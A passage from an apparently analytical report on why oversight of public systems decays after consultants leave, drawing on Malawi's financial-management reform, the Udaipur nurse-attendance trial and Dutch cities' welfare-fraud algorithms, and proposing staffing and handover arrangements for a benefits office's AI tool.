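The presence of committees and forms did not reliably show what officials did. When the project closed, 16 ministries reportedly had working audit committees that met regularly, but the 2011 assessors found that most audit committees were not functioning. The project also introduced yearly performance agreements, which covered about 20,000 civil servants by 2009 and every grade by 2015. The agreements did not affect pay. Senior staff said managers considered them in promotion decisions, but lower-level staff doubted it.

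In 2013 the government lost about US$32 million to embezzlement, in a scandal known as Cashgate. The evaluators concluded that it happened mainly because people ignored existing systems and procedures. They also found fault with the software, which was out of date, failed to flag some problems, and lacked some useful automatic checks. But most of the weaknesses they list concern supervision and the separation of duties, and a newer version of the software would not have fixed those.

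After the scandal, the National Audit Office hired outside auditors, who inspected the system's security without warning. They found password controls switched off and the network's firewall set to let in any outside connection. The staff responsible had received equipment and training in monitoring as recently as September 2013. The auditors warned that a similar fraud could happen again and made 62 recommendations, but the evaluators could not establish how many the government had carried out. Another course seems unlikely to have persuaded officials to keep password controls switched on when a national scandal had not.

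The Bank department that ran the project rated it moderately satisfactory at completion, and the evaluators agreed after a desk review. After their visit, they lowered the rating to moderately unsatisfactory. Events after 2009 explain only part of the downgrade. The evaluators also marked the project down for the money spent on the abandoned software and for high administrative costs, both of which were known when it closed.

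### Why more outside help did not solve the problem

Malawi continued to receive outside support. The World Bank approved a follow-up project in December 2012, before the scandal broke, and the US aid agency paid for a backup site and helped renew the network. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when outsiders leave, but it is good evidence that controls can remain in place without being used.

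Donors also kept much of their money out of the system. In 2012/13 they spent an estimated 46 per cent of the country's development money outside the government's budget, and therefore outside its spending control. Even the money donors held at the central bank did not go through the system, although Zambia had found a way to include such funds while keeping separate accounts.

The project originally included help for the institutions that could have forced ministries to act. By 2006 it had achieved little in parliament beyond one workshop for junior staff and general management courses for two senior staff. The Bank then dropped its support for parliament's oversight committees and the National Audit Office. Other donors took over much of this work, but the evaluators say the Bank withdrew after it met resistance to independent oversight. In 2015 the audit office still reported to the finance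 minister, whose accounts it examined, which gave its auditors an obvious reason to be careful about what they found.

President Bingu wa Mutharika governed without a parliamentary majority in his first term and took steps against corruption that won back donors' confidence. He was re-elected in 2009 with a majority, and interest in financial reform waned. The project closed the same year, so nobody can say how much of the later deterioration came from its closure and how much from the loss of the president's support.

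The government blamed the software for the scandal and invited bids for a replacement. In a brief on the project's lessons, the Independent Evaluation Group estimated that making a new system fully operational would take three to four years, during which attention would shift from enforcement to technology. Bank staff disagreed about the old system, telling the evaluators that it was no longer fit for purpose and would cost no more to replace than to upgrade. They may have been right, but officials can bypass a new system as easily as an old one if nobody refuses to pay for orders made outside it.

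### The attendance scheme in Udaipur

The Indian case is smaller, but it is easier to interpret because the researchers chose at random which clinics took part. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, studied government nurses in rural clinics in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. An earlier survey had found the clinics closed 56 per cent of the time, usually because the nurse had not come to work.

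Seva Mandir, a local charity, had already halved teacher absence in the schools it ran by recording attendance and tying pay to it. In late 2005 it agreed with the government to try something similar with nurses.

The main trial covered clinics with one nurse. Seva Mandir monitored 33 of them on Mondays, when the district required nurses to be at the clinic, and left 39 others unmonitored for comparison. A monitored nurse had to sign a register fixed to the clinic wall and stamp it with a tamper-proof clock three times a day. If she missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, the government was to dock her pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, it was to suspend her.

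The charity recorded attendance but could not punish anyone. Each month it sent its records to the nurse's supervisors at a larger health centre, who paid her salary. The supervisors could also excuse a day's absence if she had been at a meeting or doing official work in the villages, such as vaccinating children. These "exempt days" counted as attendance.

To measure the effect independently of the register, field workers visited clinics at random and photographed the nurse if they found her. From May to October 2006, they found monitored nurses at work on 59 per cent of Mondays and unmonitored nurses on 30 per cent. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43 per cent for both groups. By July 2007, monitored nurses were less likely to be at work than unmonitored ones.

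The estimate of the early gain is imprecise. Random visits to the comparison clinics began only in September 2006, so their early average covers just two months. For Mondays, the estimated difference after adjustment was 28 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about minus 1 to 57. Across all days, the difference was 24 points, with an interval from 6 to 43, which is better evidence that the scheme worked at first.

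A parallel trial in clinics with two nurses supports the same conclusion. In 16 clinics, Seva Mandir monitored the newer nurse, who had a yearly contract, on three days a week. Her attendance was initially about 15 percentage points higher than that of her unmonitored counterparts in 12 other clinics. The gain lasted longer than in the one-nurse clinics but had also disappeared by the summer of 2007. Sixteen months after the scheme began, nurses in both trials were absent more than 60 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone monitored them.

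### How exempt days replaced attendance

According to the official records from the two-nurse clinics, the monitored nurses were present for the whole day on about half of the monitored days in February 2006, absent without an excuse on almost 20 per cent and exempt on about 17 per cent. Over the following months their attendance fell, but their recorded absence did not rise. Instead, there were more exempt days and more days with a "machine problem". Supervisors docked pay at the start of the scheme but punished very few nurses in the later months.

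Nurses caused some of the machine problems. Some clocks looked as though somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse did not have to stamp the register while her clock was broken, and she could delay the repair by staying away when the charity came to fix it. The charity responded to this loophole in September 2007 by requiring nurses to hand in broken clocks at a nearby office.

The exempt days were harder to deal with because a nurse could not lie about them unless her supervisors cooperated. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings had not increased. Nurses instead reported more survey and vaccination work in the villages, which nobody could check. The supervisors refused to share their own lists of exempt days, and excuses that the head of the district's health service had ruled out reappeared in the registers.

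The weaving plants near Mumbai kept their defect records, though many plants had stopped reviewing them. In Udaipur, an outside charity kept the records and sent monthly summaries, with graphs of the rise in exempt days, to an official who had the power to act. He still let the supervisors excuse the nurses.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the position of the health officials, who probably could not refuse a scheme that came from the head of the district administration but had to face the angry nurses themselves. Cancelling a scheme that asked nurses to come to work only half the time would have been embarrassing, whereas approving exemptions was "a convenient way to save face". Because everyone had followed the rules on paper, the district head had no grounds to discipline anybody.

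Patients put little pressure on the officials. Even when staff attendance was high, the number of patients did not rise, and field workers found fewer than one patient on an average visit. Most people had already turned to private doctors and traditional healers. Those who still wanted a better public clinic would have had to persuade their representative in the state assembly, who had many villages and other demands to consider.

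J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, attributes the failure to supervisors' discretion over penalties. This is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, because a scheme without any discretion would have docked the pay of nurses who really were vaccinating children. A comparison with the charity's schools suggests another cause. In the schools, one organisation recorded attendance, paid the teachers and wanted them in class. In the clinics, the charity wanted the nurses to attend, but only the government could dock their pay. The teachers also had less job security than the permanent nurses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who enforced the rules.

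### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Capability Traps*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) try to explain how governments can spend decades on reform and barely improve at carrying out their policies. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, copying the outward form of a working institution without its function. They take the term from sociologists who study why organisations come to resemble one another.

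The argument is that an organisation needs support from funders and superiors, and can win it by getting results or by looking like organisations that do. If appearance is enough, staff who find a better way of working gain little from it and may get into trouble for breaking a rule. Donors can make this worse, because they find it easier to count new laws, procedures and training courses than to tell whether anything works better.

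Mozambique's public finances, for example, scored higher than those of every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But its laws and formal procedures averaged a B, while putting them into practice averaged a C. Officials said that the new systems required management skills they lacked and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

Isomorphic mimicry fits Malawi's inactive audit committees and its performance agreements, which existed mainly on paper, but it does not fit the finance system as a whole, and it would be misleading to call the entire reform an imitation. Managers used the finance system's reports to run their programmes. The same project's payroll system also had practical results. A 2008 audit found 708 posts with no real worker in them, which the government then deleted. Assessors gave the payroll's internal controls an A that year and again in 2011, but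 a 2015 audit found that officials were not applying them properly.

The Udaipur scheme was effective before it became a formality, so isomorphic mimicry cannot explain how it began. But it helps explain why officials kept the clocks and registers after they had stopped docking pay, since they could still use the equipment to show their superiors that they were obeying.

Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that copying is not always harmful. Washing hands prevents infection even when people don't know why. Similarly, a copied AI policy that names the person who can switch off a tool may work well in an office that had no part in writing it. A copied document is a problem only if the office assumes that having it means someone will use it.

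### Premature load bearing

The other part of Pritchett and colleagues' explanation is premature load bearing, which means giving a new institution more work than it can yet do. They compare it to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge. The scaffolding collapses, and the builders have to start again.

They use "load" to mean mainly the pressure on officials to break the rules, which grows with the gap between what a rule requires and what benefits the official who applies it. Their example is a customs officer. A high import tax gives traders a strong reason to bribe her, and complicated exemptions make the bribe easier to hide because few people can check whether a shipment really qualified. A low, uniform tax puts her under much less pressure. An organisation may work well while the pressure is low and collapse once the pressure passes a certain point, because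 an official is more likely to cheat when her colleagues do.

Governments often respond to such a collapse with a better policy, more training or more money. Some donors set up a separate unit that runs their own project well while everything around it stays the same. These responses do not necessarily reduce the pressure on the official. The same is true of Malawi's plan to replace its software.

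The theory fits Udaipur well if load means pressure rather than the amount of work. The work was light, since nurses had to attend only half of the monitored days, and supervisors had to check a short list and adjust some salaries. But supervisors were expected to punish nurses they worked with every month to enforce a rule that neither group had wanted. Exempt days also worked much like customs exemptions, because nobody could verify them.

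Malawi's case is less clear. Compliance fell between 2006 and 2008, while the government was still extending the new system, so the load on officials may have grown faster than their willingness to follow the rules. But the scandal came in 2013, when the staff already had years of experience. The decline in political support after 2009 explains the timing at least as well.

A more basic objection is that the theory can explain almost any failure after the event. Its supporters can attribute a control's collapse to too much pressure and its survival to a strong enough organisation. Testing the theory would require measuring the pressure beforehand and predicting which controls would fail. Pritchett and colleagues do not do this, and they describe the shape of their pressure-performance curve as a conjecture. They also cite the Udaipur study as an example of deep organisational failure, so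 its fit with their theory is not independent confirmation.

In their evidence on the pace of reform, the 20 fastest-improving countries on two indices of government quality improved at a rate that would raise a country's score by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely countries differ, in 12 to 14 years. This evidence is also limited, because the indices rest on subjective ratings and a single office can change much faster than a state. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that a project of a few years can change how a whole government behaves.

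A simpler explanation for most of what happened in both cases is that enforcing the rules made trouble for the people who had to do it, while the people who would have benefited had little power over them. In Udaipur, enforcement meant a quarrel with the nurses. In Malawi, it meant a delayed purchase, an awkward audit or a conflict with a powerful colleague. Isomorphic mimicry also helps explain why the unused controls stayed in place, and premature load bearing helps explain why their use can collapse quickly.

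### Signs of AI oversight that can outlast enforcement

Neither case involved AI, so applying either to the benefits office is an inference. Staff can keep making records by hand after people have stopped correcting errors, just as the tool can keep logging automatically.

| Sign of oversight | How it can continue without action | Evidence that someone acted | Who gains if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
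| Entry in the AI register | An employee changes the review date | A restriction, repair or withdrawal after a review | The tool's manager, who avoids extra work |
| Committee minutes | Members "note" a report and move on | A decision that someone later carried out | Senior managers, who avoid a cost or a dispute |
| Reviewer's sign-off | A checker clicks once per claim | Corrected claims, with reasons | Checkers and supervisors with daily targets |
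| Fault log | Staff record a fault and leave it open | A fix that the office has retested | The supplier, which avoids the cost of a repair |

Exemptions could hide the change, as they did in Udaipur. Suppose the office requires a second checker to read every claim before refusing it, unless a supervisor marks the claim as urgent. The office proposes to refuse 100 claims a month. In the first months after the consultants leave, the supervisor marks 10 of them as urgent, and two years later she marks 60. The office can still truthfully report that every refusal followed the rules, but the number of second readings has fallen from 90 to 40 a month. If the second checker finds a mistake in one of every ten claims she reads, she now prevents four wrongful refusals a month instead of nine.

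The supervisor may be honest and still use the urgent mark when she is short of staff, because her manager probably asks about the backlog every week and about second readings once a year, if at all. After a few months without complaints, this may become her normal practice.

Finding a serious fault is even less attractive. If the tool had produced faulty scores for two years, the office might have to recheck 9,600 flagged claims. At half an hour each, that would take 4,800 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A manager who reported the fault would have to find those hours, explain why nobody noticed it earlier and perhaps argue with the supplier about who pays. If she said nothing, her successor might inherit the problem and a longer list of claims to recheck.

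The consultants can also gain from oversight that exists only on paper, if their client judges them by the policies and committees in place at handover. The head of the office can gain too, because it provides something to show an inspector. Most of the losses fall on claimants whose payments are wrongly delayed or refused, and on taxpayers when the office pays claims it should have stopped.

Enforcement might still be easier for AI than it was in Udaipur. Correcting a tool does not require a supervisor to dock a colleague's pay, and a checker may be glad to see a bad tool fixed. Claimants also have a stronger reason to complain than patients who had already found another doctor. But a claimant can challenge only a decision she knows about and suspects is wrong, and someone who was overpaid is unlikely to complain.

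## Public bodies left running contractor-built AI

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients with a model it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture. The city took over development in 2018. This is the closest documented case to the hypothetical benefits office, because the city used the model to pick people for checking and kept using it after the consultants' project ended. Recipients could hardly complain about their ranking, since they had no good way to find out how the model had contributed to an investigation.

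### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the municipality's own account of the project, covers August 2016 to February 2018. Two city departments hired Accenture and the Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences. Together they built a model that compared benefit recipients with past investigations and ranked them by the likelihood that something was wrong with their benefit.

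In a 2017 pilot, the city investigated 151 people the model had ranked among the riskiest. It stopped a benefit or reclaimed money in about 40 per cent of these cases, compared with 30 per cent in a randomly chosen control group. The team expected to save about €2 million a year if the city based 3,000 investigations on the scores. At the pilot's rates, about 1,200 of these investigations would lead the city to stop a benefit or reclaim money, 300 more than if it chose people at random, and the other 1,800 would not.

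The team declared the model ready for large-scale use, in effect a good completion rating. But the same summary warned that the city's infrastructure and its means of maintaining the model were still too weak for a lasting rollout. The city's ordinary workstations could not run the analysis software. The analysts began on a laptop not connected to the city's network, then moved to a temporary server on Accenture's cloud platform. At the end of the project, the city replaced this with another temporary server because its own platform did not exist yet. The team also lacked a good description of the data.

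Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), based on an investigation with WIRED, reports that officials used the scores to rank all of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients and investigated, on average, the 1,000 with the highest scores. An earlier Lighthouse Reports article, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, dates the start of automatic selection to 2018 and reports that hundreds of people lost their benefits after an investigation. The 2018 date is compatible with the 2017 one if 2017 refers to the pilot.

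| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August to December 2016 | The project team builds models and tests them on past cases |
| January to August 2017 | The city tries the model in real investigations |
| February 2018 | The project ends, and the city takes over development that year |
| April 2021 | The city's audit office publishes a critical review |
| Later in 2021 | The city stops using the model |
| March 2023 | Lighthouse Reports and WIRED publish their analysis |

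### The review that preceded the suspension

The review, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), was by Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office. The ordinance that governs the office, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Verordening Rekenkamer Rotterdam* (2021), describes it as an independent body. In a written answer to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the national government treated the review as the audit office's own work and left the city to respond. There is no sign that Accenture, the welfare department or a national regulator commissioned the review. The city's executive accepted all six of the review's recommendations.

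The city probably suspended the model some time after April 2021, but the exact date is less certain. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*, an article on Gemeente.nu, a website for local government, says the city took the model out of use immediately. But on 19 April, four days after the review came out, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil-rights group, were still asking the council to stop the profiling. In Leijten and Bruins Slot's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022), an exchange between a member of parliament and the interior minister, the minister was still passing on the city's defence of the model in the present tense in March 2022. Lighthouse Reports, however, dates the end of its use to 2021.

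The city stopped using the model after its own auditors found a risk of bias and before anyone outside had measured it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits the journalists' 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension, but by then the model had been out of use for more than a year.

### What the city could and could not explain

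Rotterdam could explain what the model was for. The city told the minister that it had too many recipients to investigate them all within a year or two, that the model only helped choose whom to invite, and that an employee always carried out the investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, the list of 315 inputs, evaluations of the model's performance and the data scientists' handbook from the city, which handed over the model itself only when it faced possible court action.

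The city could not show how it had settled the ethical questions. Its auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, could not trace which choices officials had made and found that the city had not properly organised responsibility for the model. The city maintained that its developers critically checked whether each input was useful and non-discriminatory, but according to Leijten and Bruins Slot, the review had shown that it needed to record those checks better. The project team had kept a running document of technical decisions, but either it did not cover the ethical choices or it was of little help to the auditors three years later.

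The auditors also found that the city had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not assess whether they worked better than older methods. The 2017 pilot had made that comparison for this model, and the evaluations that reporters later received suggest that the city did some further checking, so the general finding may be too harsh here. Without guidelines, however, such checks depend on the interest of whoever runs the model and are easy to drop.

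The reporters went further than the auditors by running the model themselves, and found that it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. The model used language skills, the length of a person's last relationship, and caseworkers' opinions of how well someone could influence others. A caseworker who noted low self-esteem, perhaps to get the person help, could raise that person's risk score.

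Experts consulted by Lighthouse Reports judged the model little better than random selection. The pilot's result was more favourable but does not necessarily contradict their judgment, because a hit rate of 40 per cent instead of 30 is a modest gain. The model may also have changed, or become less accurate, after 2017.

Feathers recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that officials accidentally sent the reporters the training data inside the source code of some charts. The public learned how the model worked six years after its first use. The city had held the same data, code and model throughout, and could have run a similar analysis much earlier if it had assigned someone to do it.

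### Faults in the design and faults after the handover

| Fault | When it probably arose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned only from people the city had already investigated | Design | The team trained it on the results of past investigations |
| Caseworkers' subjective notes fed into the scores | Design | The team planned from the start to analyse written interview reports |
| The city lacked a permanent platform and proper maintenance | Before the handover | The team recorded both problems in February 2018 |
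| The city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody responsible for them overall | Before the handover, and not repaired afterwards | Auditors found both gaps in 2021 |
| No rule required the city to keep comparing the model with older methods | After the handover | The pilot made the comparison once |

The first fault is probably the most serious. If investigators had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more problems among them, and a model trained on the results would rank those groups as riskier. Gemeente.nu notes that data on all recipients would have been more suitable. Accenture's departure did not cause this bias, and there is little reason to think the firm would have removed it had it stayed, since it had helped design the model.

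For years after the handover, the city kept using the model without finding the bias. The city may also bear some responsibility for the inputs, since it continued developing the model after 2018 and could have added or removed inputs.

Rotterdam therefore lacked oversight capacity mostly because the project never created it. The best candidate for real decay is the comparison with a random group. The project team carried it out properly in 2017, but the auditors did not find it as a standing practice in 2021.

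### Walcheren and Michigan

In 2020, officials in Walcheren, in the south-west of the Netherlands, found that they did not understand their own fraud-detection system. Someone who understood it may have left, which would be decay, or this may be another case where nobody ever built the capacity to oversee the system.

Small public bodies are more likely to be left running AI that contractors built. According to Leijten and Bruins Slot, large Dutch government organisations more often have the capacity to develop algorithms themselves, while well-known suppliers to the rest include Accenture, Deloitte and Capgemini. A small body can also pay an outsider to check its algorithms, as the municipality of Nissewaard did when it asked the research institute TNO to assess its fraud algorithms. That may work well as a single check, but the municipality then depends on a second outside organisation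 to understand what it bought from the first.

Michigan kept using a faulty system even after the damage became public. In 2013 the state launched MiDAS, which automatically accused people of unemployment fraud. Feathers puts its error rate at 93 per cent and reports that it wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes. In 2021 more than 30 state legislators backed a bill that would have required an independent expert to examine the code, but it never got out of committee. In 2023 the state was still running the system, with some reforms, and lawyers for the people it had accused still did not fully know how it worked.

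Feathers also describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, tried to learn about another supplier's fraud-detection software. Some government agencies released their contracts, which listed validation tests among the deliverables. When the group asked for the results, the agencies resisted, sometimes calling them proprietary or confidential. A public body that has received such results may be able to use them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so.

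### Amsterdam's live pilot

Amsterdam tested its own model, Smart Check, and stopped the project when the results were bad. The city began designing the model in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications. The city forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

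The developers avoided several of Rotterdam's design choices. Smart Check used 15 characteristics instead of 315 and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to follow. It still had to train the model on the results of 3,400 earlier investigations, so past bias could enter the model.

In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. After the analysts changed the weight of different groups in the training data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests it picked out suspect applications 20 per cent more accurately than caseworkers.

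These gains disappeared in the live pilot, which began in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. A caseworker also reviewed each one. Smart Check flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding those that needed investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, against women and people with Dutch nationality. A city that had relied on the laboratory results would have deployed the model believing it was fair and accurate.

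Several things allowed Amsterdam to discover this and act on it. Its own analysts could retrain the model and compare errors between groups. They had also measured bias in the caseworkers' decisions, which gave them a baseline for the model. The city had decided beforehand to judge the pilot on both fairness and effectiveness. Because caseworkers were still reviewing every application, the city could switch the model off without finding another way to do the work.

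Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although some members of the technical team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project since 2022, and some elected councillors were sceptical, so continuing would have been politically damaging. The health officials in Udaipur had the opposite incentive.

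The city estimated the cost of Smart Check at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte, one of the organisations that had approved the project. The total covers several years of development and the test, but it is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. It is less than a quarter of the savings the city had forecast for a single year.

Smart Check provides little evidence about how long such capacity lasts, because the city stopped the project while the team was still in place. A consultant managed the pilot, so the team was not entirely internal, and one of the data scientists no longer works for the city. After rejecting the faulty model, Amsterdam went back to the process it was meant to replace, in which caseworkers' decisions were, by the city's own analysis, biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on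 that bias.

### Rotterdam's new governance

After the 2021 review, Rotterdam turned to consultants again. Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021) designed an oversight system for the city on behalf of the consultancy Berenschot in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*. They proposed three screening questions to identify high-risk algorithms, an impact assessment for each one, a register, an advisory board of outside experts, and a new post for an algorithm expert who would need to understand both the mathematics and the law. The city already had people who understood one or the other, but nobody who could connect the two.

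Rotterdam adopted its first version of this governance in 2022. A second consultancy, Highberg, later temporarily filled the expert role. Highberg writes on its website that its staff managed the register, carried out the governance procedures and conducted more than 100 interviews to find algorithms across the city. It concludes that it gave the city "a solid foundation", and quotes a city manager who credits its experts with keeping Rotterdam in a leading position. The page is undated and promotes the firm's services, so its claims need checking against other documents.

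Some public bodies keep their oversight capacity after the consultants leave. *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023), one city's own evaluation, found that the foundation was in place, although the governance still had to mature. By 2024 the city had linked its algorithm register to the national one.

The staffing was much less stable. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024), the advisory board's first annual report, records that the post of algorithm expert changed hands three times between August 2022 and December 2023. The city struggled to find anyone good enough and hired temporary experts, probably including Highberg's. At the 20 per cent yearly turnover assumed for the benefits office, a single post would change hands about once every five years. The city had a permanent expert again from October 2023, but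 the board still considered the post vulnerable. In November 2022 it had advised the city to write down what the expert knew and spread the work among more people.

The board became weaker than its designers had intended. Wierenga and colleagues wanted it to check once or twice a year whether officials had followed the procedures, but the city gave it an advisory role and expressly no power of control. In its first 17 months, the board held four regular meetings and made 42 recommendations, of which the city declined one. The members' fees came to just under €12,000. The city got useful advice, but the members had little time to prepare and could not follow up what happened inside departments. In its own review, the board warned people not to mistake it for a supervisory body.

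In 2024 the audit office returned, this time at the council's request. The auditors found more than 60 possibly risky algorithms, Gemeente.nu reports. The city's register listed 20 that September, eight of them high-risk. Even if all 20 were among those the auditors found, the register covered at most a third of them. The comparison is rough because the counts date from different months and the city also keeps an internal register with more entries. The auditors found it unclear how officials arrived at their risk assessments, and the office's director called internal supervision weak.

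Her main criticism was that officials were deciding which ethical risks were acceptable, a political choice that she thought belonged to elected councillors. Struijvenberg (2024), the city official responsible for the organisation, replied with a plan to let the council choose guiding values from an existing code and to have a policy framework ready by mid-2025. The council approved its values in October 2025.

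The city also sought outside advice again. *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) sets out a new framework based partly on that advice, but leaves the practical guidance on roles, bias and purchasing for later. The algorithm expert is still responsible for writing policy, running the register and answering political questions, although the framework also mentions a wider working group on algorithms.

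Rotterdam used outside experts to build the model, design its oversight, fill the main oversight post and advise on a redesign. Each engagement may have been sensible, and the city has more oversight than it had in 2018. But Highberg's phrase "solid foundation" fits the register and the procedures better than the city's ability to run them with its own staff.

An audit in Utrecht, another large Dutch city, found a similar gap. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) summarises the auditors' conclusion that the city has a policy for responsible use but has not done enough to put it into practice. Staff apply the internal guidelines inconsistently, and mostly nobody monitors the risks or follows up on them. The auditors recommended more central control, better training, and ethical assessments that leave less to departments' discretion. Malawi's finance system had the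 same problem.

### How these cases came to light

These cases can show how oversight fails but not how often, because they are not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 requests for information to public bodies in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Rotterdam may therefore be more open than most, and perhaps better organised, since it could still find the files. The cities that refused may have had worse systems, or they may have had good systems and cautious lawyers. Michigan's system became known because it harmed so many people.

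The Rotterdam and Amsterdam cases cannot isolate the effect of a contractor leaving. Rotterdam changed its model after 2018, while public attitudes to such systems were also changing. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which authorities using an algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Without that scandal, Rotterdam might have kept its model for longer. Amsterdam differs from Rotterdam in its staff, model and politics, and it started later, when it could learn from other cities' mistakes.

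Rotterdam could have repeated the pilot's comparison between top-ranked and randomly chosen recipients every year and published the results. Those results would show whether the model's ten-point lead over random selection shrank after Accenture left.

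## Arrangements that keep oversight staffed and used

Repeating Rotterdam's comparison every year would have required money, someone able to run it and a manager who wanted to know the result. A study of aid projects in four countries found that similar conditions largely determined which benefits lasted after the projects ended. A public body can try to secure these conditions through its work with the consultants, its staffing and budget, its contracts, and a rule for what happens when nobody is left to oversee the system. The evidence is much stronger for some of these arrangements than for others.

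The cost estimates below use invented rates of €1,000 a day for a consultant and €60,000 a year for an employee working 1,600 hours, or €37.50 an hour.

### What lasted after aid projects in four countries

*Sustaining Development* (Rogers and Coates, 2015) examines 12 projects that the US food-aid programme had funded in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya. Six charities ran the projects, whose work included training village health workers, building water systems and helping farmers sell their crops. A team from Tufts University interviewed staff, officials and beneficiaries around the time the projects ended and, in most of the countries, one and two years later. Two to three years after each project ended, the team repeated that project's final survey and compared the results.

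Good results at the end of a project did not reliably predict good results later, and large gains were no more likely to last than small ones. In Bolivia, handwashing improved substantially during the projects and then declined, sometimes below its original level.

Rogers and Coates concluded that an activity needs resources, capacity and motivation to last. Resources are a continuing source of money and supplies. Capacity means technical and managerial skill, with some way to renew it. Motivation means that both a service's providers and its users have a reason to continue. No project in the study achieved lasting results without all three in place before it ended.

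| Activity | Resources | Capacity | Motivation | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piped water in Bolivia and Honduras | User fees | Trained water committees | Households valued water at home | Lasted |
| Water-quality testing in the same places | Committees could afford it | Committees could have hired a tester | Clear water seemed safe, and users disliked chlorine | Stopped |
| Village health workers in Kenya | No replacement supplies | No refresher training | No pay, and falling demand | Active in name only |
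| Village animal-health workers in Kenya | Fees from the start | Skills that grew with practice | Profit | Lasted |
| Savings groups in Kenya | Members' own savings | A year of training | Financial returns | Lasted and grew |

Water-quality testing most resembles the benefits office's monthly sample of unflagged claims, since both look for problems that nobody can see. The charities arranged the tests until they left, so the water committees never practised arranging them. The pipes kept delivering water without the tests, just as the office's tool would keep ranking claims without the monthly sample.

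The study also examined linkages, or ties to a ministry, company or other body that can supply money, training or encouragement. In Honduras, every community in the projects had a health worker when the charities left. Two years later, 90 to 97 per cent of communities with a government health programme still had an active health worker, compared with 47 to 62 per cent of those without a programme. Part of the gap may exist because the government placed its programmes in communities that were easier to serve.

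Links with other bodies helped only if the other body had the means and the will to do its part. Kenya's government could not support the health workers it was supposed to take over, and sometimes did not know that the charities expected it to. Links between similar groups, such as health workers in neighbouring villages, mostly achieved little. A benefits office should therefore be wary of a plan that relies on a network of AI officers who have no time or travel money.

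The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of an exit from those of a drought or a political crisis. The researchers treated a change that was not statistically significant as a sign that a benefit might have lasted, which can make lasting benefits look more common than they were. They also derived the three conditions from their first interviews and then tested them on the same projects. Motivation is especially hard to judge separately from whether the work continued, because the clearest sign that people have lost motivation is that they stop doing the work.

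### Joint work and gradual withdrawal

In joint work, the office's employees do each oversight task alongside the consultants. A consultant might draw the first monthly sample while the office's analyst watches. By the fourth month, the analyst draws it and the consultant checks it. This addresses the loss of skills that only the consultants had.

The best evidence for having consultants work alongside staff comes from weaving plants near Mumbai, where the effects of hands-on help lasted longer than those of recommendations. *Lessons learned* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, also favours teams that combine consultants and civil servants. Its main example is the UK's Building Safety Regulator, but the evidence that the approach worked there comes from the organisation that set up the regulator.

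Joint work takes 1,200 hours of staff time, worth €45,000, if two employees spend half their time on a nine-month project. It also slows the consultants down, so a manager with a deadline will be tempted to let them do the work alone.

In a gradual withdrawal, the consultants stop doing the tasks before their contract ends but remain available for questions. The charity CARE did this with the savings groups in Kenya, training each group for about a year and then letting it run itself well before CARE left the area. Farmers in Honduras provide a rougher comparison. Where a charity provided marketing services until its last day, the share of farmers selling crops fell sharply after it left. In an area where farmers had at least a year of independence before the project ended, a smaller share were selling at the end, but that share held steady. Many farmers in the second area grew coffee, which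 was fetching a good price at the time, so the slower exit may not be the only reason.

The benefits office's consultants could hand over every routine task by the sixth month of a nine-month contract and spend the last three months watching. They could then return for two days at a time, three, six, 12 and 24 months after the contract ends, at a cost of €8,000 for the eight days. On each visit they would ask to see the latest sample and the overrides, and help fix any problems. The office could hold back part of the fee until the 12-month visit confirmed that its own staff were doing the work. There is little direct evidence on such visits, but they are cheap and give someone a reason to have the sample ready.

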